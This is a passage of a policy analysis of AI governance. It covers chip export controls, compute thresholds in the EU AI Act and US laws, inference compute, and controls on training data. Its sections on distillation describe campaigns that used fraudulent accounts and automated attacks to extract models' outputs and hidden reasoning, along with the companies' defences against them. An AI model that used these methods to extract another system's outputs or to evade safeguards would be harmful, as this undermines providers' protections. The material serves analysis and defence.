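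The Megaspeed case is weak evidence against the claim that compute is easy to detect, since a buyer this large is hard to overlook. It was harder to find out who was using the chips and then to act on a suspicion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government listed it. A concentrated supply chain has the advantage that one seller can quickly cut off a customer, but this leaves enforcement partly to a company that earns money from the sales. The case therefore strengthens the objection about enforcement that Buchanan acknowledged but did not accept. We can't use it to estimate how many chips leak overall, because an investigation that became a scandal isn't representative.

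### How far behind Chinese developers are

If the controls work, Chinese models should trail American ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, with an even larger gap in computing power.

By recent estimates, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at about four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, later found a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of task that models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

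The gap in cyber skills seems to be somewhat wider. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents these figures as a lag in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cyber index and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

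All of these numbers depend on the tests used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

It is tempting to conclude from a four-month lag that the controls failed. But the frontier moves so fast that even a severe shortage of compute translates into a short delay. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor $g$ each year, a developer with $k$ times less of it trails by

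$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

With growth of 15 to 30 times a year, as in the earlier examples, a threefold disadvantage in compute produces a lag of about four to five months, and a tenfold disadvantage produces a lag of eight to ten months. The formula assumes equally good methods and doesn't account for how a country divides its chips among companies, so it can't confirm that the chip shortage caused the lag. But a lag of a few months is compatible with a large effect on compute.

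The same formula gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without controls. Each doubling of a Chinese developer's training compute would have cut its lag by about two and a half to three months, if it could use the extra chips as effectively as those it already had. Two doublings would have eliminated a lag of four or five months. Nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have bought that many more chips. Demand was clearly large, since the 880,000 chips that the US government approved equal nearly a fifth of CSIS's estimate for the whole country, and many of the chips already there were probably weaker. But money, electricity and competition from American buyers would also have limited purchases.

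Open-weight models are also a flawed measure of the effect of export controls. Raschka found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. Amazon faces no export controls and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so part of any open-weight lag must come from factors other than a lack of chips, such as what a company chooses to build and release. Chinese developers may also have better models that they haven't released, as American ones do.

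Other factors also affect the lag. Chinese companies can shorten it by learning from published work and perhaps from the outputs of American models (distillation). The controls themselves pushed developers towards models that run efficiently, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also rent many of the chips they couldn't buy, so the figures reflect incomplete controls and don't show what strict denial would do.

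In November 2026, reports emerged that Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, while data centres in the region had spare capacity. A company delaying a model because it has lost chips is better evidence that compute matters than any comparison of test scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which relays these reports from Reuters and Bloomberg, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, a forecast that also assumes American companies will get better at preventing distillation. The new rule gave existing customers until February, so earlier restrictions by data centres and Nvidia probably contributed more to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia had told operators in November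 to get at least 51% of their business from outside China.

Some supporters of the controls never expected them to keep China from building frontier models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes their aim as denying China the benefits of using AI throughout its economy, which takes a lot of inference compute. The lag in months does not measure whether the controls achieve this. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so a country can have an excellent model and too few chips to offer it to everyone. Outside China the shortage matters less, because any cloud company with enough chips can run an open-weight model. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, were Chinese.

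### Objections to controlling compute

Ball, who later advised the White House on AI and then joined OpenAI, thought the Biden administration's controls had worked reasonably well, but he worried about the long run. The controls seem to have made China invest even more in its own chip industry, and once that industry is complete, the United States will have nothing left to withhold. DeepSeek's move from Nvidia's chips and software to Huawei's is a step towards a complete Chinese industry.

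One reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and that the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory make that industry harder to build. This reply is convincing if the aim is to gain a few years. It is less convincing if the aim is for compute to support a lasting limit on AI, because that would eventually require the cooperation of whoever runs the second supply chain. Ball regards such a chain as inevitable. The value of the controls depends largely on when it arrives, which nobody knows.

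The controls can also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, list this among its risks, alongside threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. Officials who grant licences help decide which countries and companies can build advanced AI. The November rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in five countries, because their local competitors need a licence and they don't. Sastry and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the list of controlled technology regularly and giving those affected procedural protection. These measures would help universities and small companies but do little for a Malaysian cloud provider, since the rule treats American ownership as a protection against diversion.

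Chatham House argues that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. It recommends adding compute thresholds, limits on who can query advanced models, and identity checks for cloud customers, since getting around all of them is harder than getting around one. It also warns that people will exploit gaps between national rules unless allies cooperate on these measures.

Finally, Ball argues that compute controls are much better suited to denying AI capability to other countries than to regulating AI at home. A government that wants its own economy to benefit from AI has no reason to deprive it of chips. It could instead require chips that monitor what they compute, but he regards that as a security vulnerability at best and a means of mass surveillance at worst. Such a requirement might also drive users to unmonitored hardware.

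Ball's argument against monitoring chips is good. The argument against limiting compute at home is weaker, because it assumes that the government doesn't want its own frontier developers to slow down. If it does want that, it can use powers it lacks abroad to inspect data centres, demand records and take companies to court. Ball supports some rules for data centres, such as quicker permits in exchange for strong cybersecurity. A domestic limit could similarly be targeted, applying only to the few companies that train the largest models, provided that lawmakers can define which training runs are too large.

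## Compute thresholds on training runs

Lawmakers usually define a large training run with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, is $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer that crosses it may still finish the run and sell the model, but takes on duties that smaller developers don't have.

### How the European threshold works

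Under Article 51 of the Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The model then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers must generally include in the total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the initial stage. If they train on non-public text generated by another model, they must also count the compute used to generate it. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

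The total leaves out some large uses of compute. Developers needn't count experiments that improve a model only by teaching the researchers something, and experiments take up much of a leading company's research compute. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained on a larger "parent" model's output, they needn't count the compute that trained the parent. Suppose a company uses another developer's model, which took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, to write training material for a smaller one. The company spends $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on writing the material and training the smaller model. That model stays below the threshold, although it may owe much of its ability to the larger one. Counting the parent's compute fairly would be hard, since a hundred small models can share one parent, but leaving it out makes it easy to stay below the threshold by using distillation.

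The arithmetic is simple. For a common type of language model with $P$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens (short pieces of text), the total is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

Training a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens takes $10^{25}$ FLOP. Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 23 days. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in these estimates.

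Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute for as long as it works on the model.

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and safeguards don't count in the developer's favour. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan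 reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

American rules have used a higher threshold, $10^{26}$ FLOP. The executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 required developers to report training runs above that level, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026). At least two state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, use the same number to define a frontier model, and California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with large revenues.

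### Why regulators count calculations

A regulator can learn the size of a training run before the model exists. Tests of what the model can do come later, when someone might already have stolen it or started using it inside the company. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to stop very large runs, and they prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger partly because testers can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. This is a good argument for an early trigger but a weaker one for relying on compute alone, because a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold would also avoid any tests required only above it.

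Thresholds also spare small developers. The models with roughly one billion weights in the Commission's sample took at most $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, a fifteenth of the amount that triggers the heavier duties. Many European businesses only adapt models that others have built. The rules for general-purpose models apply to them only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

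### How a fixed threshold decays

Better methods steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If efficiency grows by a factor $r$ each year, the requirement falls from $C_0$ to $C_1$ in

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates of $r$ from 3 to 60. Suppose a capability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Requirement falls to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Requirement falls to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
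|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

The highest rate applies to developers who are catching up, and it is probably too high. But this is the relevant case, because the threshold fails as soon as anyone can reach the capability with less compute. The threshold's useful life probably falls between the extremes in the table, and that wide range makes it hard for legislators to plan.

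A limit set at $10^{26}$ FLOP would start to fail almost immediately, since the next developer to reach the capability would need a little less. A limit of $10^{25}$ begins with a tenfold margin, and the first column of results shows how long that margin lasts. To preserve it, lawmakers would have to divide the limit by three every year, or by 60 in the worst case. The 30% error that the Commission tolerates is small by comparison, since it corresponds to less than three months of progress even at the slowest rate.

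In Europe, however, the complaint in 2026 was that the threshold had become too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update experts and governments were asking for. An internal note had apparently listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In late July the law still set the threshold at $10^{25}$.

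These opposite complaints reflect different purposes for the threshold. The AI Act's heavier duties are for models that match "the most advanced" ones, so its threshold has to rise as those models use more compute. A government that fears one particular capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as methods improve. A single number can't serve both purposes for long. The Act lets the Commission amend the figure without a new law, which makes revision faster but leaves open whether to raise or lower it.

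Lowering the threshold makes regulation more burdensome. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, duties designed for a handful of companies would apply to training runs not much larger than those behind some one-billion-weight models. A thousand H100s could reach that threshold in about 23 days. A notification requirement would only add paperwork, but a ban would require inspectors to monitor every cluster capable of such a run. Barnett expects this monitoring to become unworkable if efficiency keeps improving, with the extreme case being a dangerous model that someone can train on a single consumer graphics card. Spreading training over many sites would also make it harder to detect, because no single site would need to look large.

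Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This bases the threshold on evidence, but the evidence is available only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. The threshold therefore needs a safety margin, as they acknowledge, and a bigger margin covers more harmless models.

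### GPT-5 and the link to capability

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are usually more capable. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits this assumption poorly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation.

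The explanation is post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on that first stage as on post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for reasoning models made extra post-training far more valuable. In an illustration with round numbers, Epoch AI suggests that a $20 million first stage followed by $2 million of the new post-training could produce as good a model as a $200 million first stage. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies from one test to another.

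OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, time and post-training data than OpenAI had, while competitors were ahead of it in coding. The saving was therefore partly due to timing. Epoch AI expected post-training to grow until it was no longer a small part of the total, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

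GPT-5 is poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. This is a problem for regulators because much of that compute went into experiments, which the European count leaves out.

The American threshold looks more likely than the European one to miss leading models. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so most of those models used less than about $6 \times 10^{25}$. On these estimates, a company could have had the best model in the world and still been below $10^{26}$. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than that group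 without clearly outperforming its rivals.

### Whether small models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large budgets will buy less and less of an advantage. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and use the formula

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7,$$

where $C$ is effective compute. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by about 30%, so every further increase achieves less than the one before.

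They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that become 1.4 times cheaper to use and methods that become 2.8 times more efficient each year. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If both developers start with the same budget, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten years.

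But the small developer's delay keeps growing. It reaches each level of loss later than the leader did, and after $t$ years the delay is

$$t\left(1 - \frac{\ln 3.9}{\ln 14}\right) \approx 0.48\,t.$$

After ten years, the small developer has only reached the level that the leader passed almost five years earlier. The gap in loss between them still shrinks, because the leader's later improvements lower its loss very little. A regulator needs to know whether those improvements also have little effect on what the model can do in practice.

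Small differences in accuracy may matter more on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without error 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will do so 13% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. They also doubt that their mathematical model applies to reinforcement learning, to training on AI-generated material, or to contests in which opponents search for each other's weaknesses. Their formula describes how well an AI model learns to predict a fixed body of human text, and developers increasingly train models in other ways.

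Their own evidence is stronger for people who use models than for those who train them. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best one quickly approached the best model at any price on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Among models of a fixed size, which they used as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing.

In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by only a few months, which supports part of the argument. But these models come from companies with large and growing budgets, so their short lag doesn't show what happens to a developer whose budget stays fixed. Barnett also saw no clear sign in 2026 that frontier capabilities were growing more slowly, so diminishing returns had not obviously set in.

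Better evidence about small models comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, and concludes that new capabilities will probably be widely available within a year. But a model that runs on a home computer may have come from a developer with a huge data centre. A law on training can still apply to that developer before the model's release if the computing power it counts includes enough of the work behind the model. A threshold would not cover small developers at all if they could train such a model by themselves, but there is much less evidence that they can.

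Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute may not stop frontier capabilities from spreading. They describe the years when large developers are well ahead as a time to learn to handle powerful models safely, and suggest that governments may later have to regulate data, algorithms or research. This advice makes sense even if small developers never fully catch up, because a dangerous capability can spread to models that are weaker overall.

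### Compute spent after training

The existing thresholds don't count the compute that reasoning models use when they answer. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training if the model answers straight away might take only $10^{24}$ if the model reasons at length or produces many answers and picks the best.

Villalobos and Atkinson proposed a simple account in 2023 in which a developer can halve training compute by doubling inference compute, without losing performance. Cutting training compute by a factor of 100 would then require 100 times as much compute for every answer. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, or $2 \times 10^{15}$ for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A hundred times as much is $2 \times 10^{17}$, which takes about seven minutes on one H100 at half its peak speed. That increase would ruin a company with millions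 of customers but would hardly matter to someone who wants one answer to a dangerous question. The tradeoff is unlikely to hold over such a wide range for every task, but where it does, the threshold gives little protection against a patient user.

Developers also can't notify a regulator of this compute in advance, because customers decide how much of it to use. With an open-weight model, the developer may never find out how much was used.

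Rules on inference could start with cloud companies, which could check the identity of customers who run many copies of a model and keep records of very large jobs. This is harder than checking customers who train models, since inference often arrives as a stream of small automated requests. Regulators could also require tests at the largest inference budget a customer might plausibly use. The AI Act already provides a basis for such tests, because its risk-assessment duties apply throughout a model's life once the model crosses the threshold, but they don't cover models that never cross it.

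Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying what is running and enforcing rules. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove its built-in safeguards. Inspecting individual queries intrudes on privacy far more than counting the chips in a training run does.

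A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so Barnett thinks it would be far cheaper for governments to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to police every place where someone could run it. But he points out that if a dangerous use needs a great deal of inference, it may require a cluster so large that inspectors would already be watching it.

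## Data as an input and as a point of control

If limits on compute stop working, governments may turn to data, since a neural network learns nothing without examples. But developers use different kinds of data at each stage of training, and governments could withhold some kinds much more easily than others.

### What developers train on

Pre-training uses far more text than any other stage of training. Ordinary web text is good enough because the model only has to predict the next word, which the text already contains. After pre-training, the model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question by adding more questions.

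Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people, often experts such as doctors or programmers. This stage needs far fewer examples, but each one costs money.

For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, developers need tasks that software can mark, but they do not need worked solutions. A task might be a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests.

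### The limits of public text

Public text is the kind of data most likely to run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. They rely on *Will we run out of data?* (2024), in which Pablo Villalobos and others estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

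A rough calculation shows why the date falls where it does. Meta's Llama 3 of 2024, with 70 billion weights, took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, according to an estimate cited by Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*. By the formula $C \approx 6PD$, that means about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide the increase equally between bigger networks and more text. The text they need then grows by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2 times, a year. A single training run will need the whole stock after

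$$t = \frac{\ln(300/15)}{\ln\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.7\ \text{years},$$

which is around the start of 2028. A stock ten times larger would postpone the shortage by less than three years.

Developers can keep using all the text they have after that date, but they can't keep increasing the amount in proportion to the size of their networks. The 2024 estimate also predates reasoning models, which get much of their skill from automatically graded tasks.

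Developers can also get around the shortage by having a model write training material, known as synthetic data. The difficulty is telling good material from bad. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. From 1,000 attempts, a perfect checker would find about ten correct solutions for the model to learn from. If the checker also accepted 5% of the wrong answers, it would add about 50 wrong solutions, and about five-sixths of the new training material would be wrong.

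Software can check answers in mathematics and programming quickly and fairly reliably. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect that progress may depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. If software checks an attempt in ten seconds, one computer can check about 120,000 attempts during a two-week laboratory experiment. AI research is closer to programming, because an AI agent can often change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. A shortage of text would therefore probably hold back some subjects much more than others, and AI research might not be one of the worst affected.

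### How distillation works

Developers can also get training data from someone else's model through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model.

1. The developer starts with a student that has already been through pre-training.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of questions and tasks, usually in areas where the student is weak.
3. It saves the teacher's responses, with as much of the reasoning as it can get, and throws out the bad ones.
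4. It trains the student to produce the saved response to each question.

The student's developer doesn't see the teacher's training data or repeat its training. The teacher may have needed thousands of attempts to find a good way to solve a problem, but the student only has to learn from the one that worked.

This part of the work needs little compute. Training a student model with 100 billion weights on 100 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each takes about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the European threshold. Pre-training the student takes much more, but a developer can avoid that by starting from an open-weight model.

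DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model, R1, gives the clearest public measurement of how much ability distillation transfers. DeepSeek trained Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is far larger. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, it solved only 47%. Mathematics is a favourable case, and a model that scores well on a test can still be weak elsewhere, but these are large gains from a modest amount of data.

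### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Both companies say that competitors are distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

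Anthropic later reported larger figures. In a June letter to two US senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's total between May and July at over 151 million. The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

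OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, starting in July, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and linked people at the centre of the campaign to Moonshot. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

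These counts come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't easily check them. Moonshot has denied making Kimi K3 by distillation, and the Chinese government rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and FBI make an even stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, without measuring what the models gained. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 also includes GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1.

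The companies haven't published a measurement of the total gain either. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called it "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't give a precise figure. Anthropic later said its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it again gave no numbers.

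OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a controlled comparison the company ran, in which each training run started from the same pre-trained student model. In the baseline, the student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see from the teacher model. OpenAI then tested how much more the student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests and kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning. This is evidence that hidden reasoning is worth protecting, but it doesn't show how much a competitor gains from distillation overall.

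Anthropic argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove export controls have failed, because part of that progress depends on distilling American models. It adds that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. Both points are plausible, and distillation may well be part of the reason Chinese models are only slightly behind. But if so, chip controls can't protect a lead for long while competitors can still query the leader's models.

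### Disclosure and copyright

The mildest way to regulate data is to make developers disclose what they trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This doesn't directly slow development, but it helps copyright holders identify which developers to sue and could prompt a regulator to ask about a worrying source. Gupta and colleagues want standard documentation of where each part of a dataset came from and what risky information it contains, so that officials can estimate what a model might be able to do before anyone tests it.

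It is hard to tell from a finished model whether a record of its training data is complete. Models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have got ChatGPT to reproduce personal details of dozens of people. Extracting a document from a model can prove that the developer used it, but failing to extract it proves very little.

Copyright can make pre-training more expensive and lets publishers refuse to license their work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over pirated books. The judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful, and that the problem was how the company had obtained and kept the pirated copies. The settlement is less than a third of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Because a frontier developer can afford such a bill and a university can't, compulsory licensing might strengthen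 the companies that a government most wants to restrain. Licence fees are also unrelated to how dangerous the material is, since a publisher can charge as much for poetry as for virology.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers complaining about distillation are themselves widely accused of using other people's data without permission.

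### Removing hazardous data

A more targeted approach is to remove dangerous material before training. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

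Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models withstood as many as 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pre-training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

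The filtered models could still use hazardous information when somebody included it in the question or let them search for it. They were also small, and a more capable model might work out what the filter had removed by combining harmless pieces of information, which Gupta and colleagues call derivation. They also note that models are especially likely to memorise unusual documents, so a model may memorise the few hazardous ones that a filter misses.

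Filtering data probably works better for removing facts than for removing skills. According to Anthropic, a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. OpenAI says, for example, that harmless coding answers can teach a student model skills useful for attacks. A developer can delete a description of a pathogen and keep the model good at programming, but not if the developer also removes everything useful for hacking.

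Filtering therefore wouldn't slow AI progress in general, but it could slow the spread of particular knowledge, provided that developers cooperate.

### Restricting biological data

A government could also limit who gets specialised biological data, such as measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. This would mainly slow the development of models built for biology, since language models don't need most of this data. Some developers have left out such data voluntarily. For example, the Arc Institute and its partners excluded viruses that infect animals and plants when they trained Evo 2, a DNA model they released in 2025.

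Access rules work best for unpublished measurements, which require expensive laboratory experiments and which often only a few institutions hold. The rules work less well for old data, since many laboratories already have copies. Restrictions would also burden vaccine research, so a sensible rule would have to give qualified researchers access without months of delay.

### Limiting access to model outputs

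Companies that sell access to a model can try to stop customers from distilling it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests new defences cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

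These are large improvements, though the companies measured them themselves. If Anthropic's reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment. The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek selected its examples carefully and included R1's reasoning, while Anthropic now better protects its models' reasoning. It still suggests that a 90% reduction might not be enough.

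Competitors can also buy saved conversations from resellers, who look like ordinary customers to the model's owner. The owner of an open-weight model can't limit its outputs at all. The South China Morning Post claimed that Thinking Machines, an American company, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model.

Stricter limits burden legitimate users. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a tradeoff between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why, which could be a serious problem for someone using the model to check software or read medical records.

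### The case for regulating data

Gupta and colleagues want data to be central to AI regulation because a small model with the right data can outperform a much larger one. They give the example of UniLSeg, a model that finds the part of a picture matching a description. It has 170 million weights and scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with 73.4 for Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. Regulators applying a rule based on size or training compute would scrutinize PaliGemma more, even though it scored lower.

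They also argue that governments already have laws on personal information, classified material and images of child abuse, and could apply these to training data without inventing a definition of a "frontier" model. And restricting data can prevent a harmful ability before the developer has spent any compute on it.

The UniLSeg example is good evidence against judging every model by its size. It is weaker evidence for regulating data, because UniLSeg is a specialized model, PaliGemma is a general-purpose one, and they differ in design as well as data. The point about existing law is stronger, but it covers only material that is already illegal or restricted, and most of the data that makes a frontier model capable is neither.

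Scored on the tests that Sastry and colleagues proposed, the main kinds of data differ a good deal.

| Kind of data | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Concentrated supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Hardly | No, copies are everywhere | Length only | No |
| Expert demonstrations | Hardly | While the owner keeps them private | Number, but not quality | Varies |
| Specialised biological data | Partly | If unpublished | Partly | Often |
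| Outputs of closed models | By the provider, at high volume | Partly, because customers can resell them | Yes, by the provider | Yes |

Public text is the worst kind of data to use as a point of control, although pre-training needs it most. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which anyone can copy onto a few large hard drives. An inspector who found the drives would learn little from their size.

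Data is also hard to count. Gupta and colleagues admit that it remains unclear what a "data point" is, and the number of tokens in a document depends on how the developer splits the text. A legal limit on tokens would also count a page of advertising the same as a page of expert reasoning. Developers would respond by keeping the higher-quality text, so the limit might slow them a little at first and then lead them to get more from less data.

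## Researchers and the restriction of research

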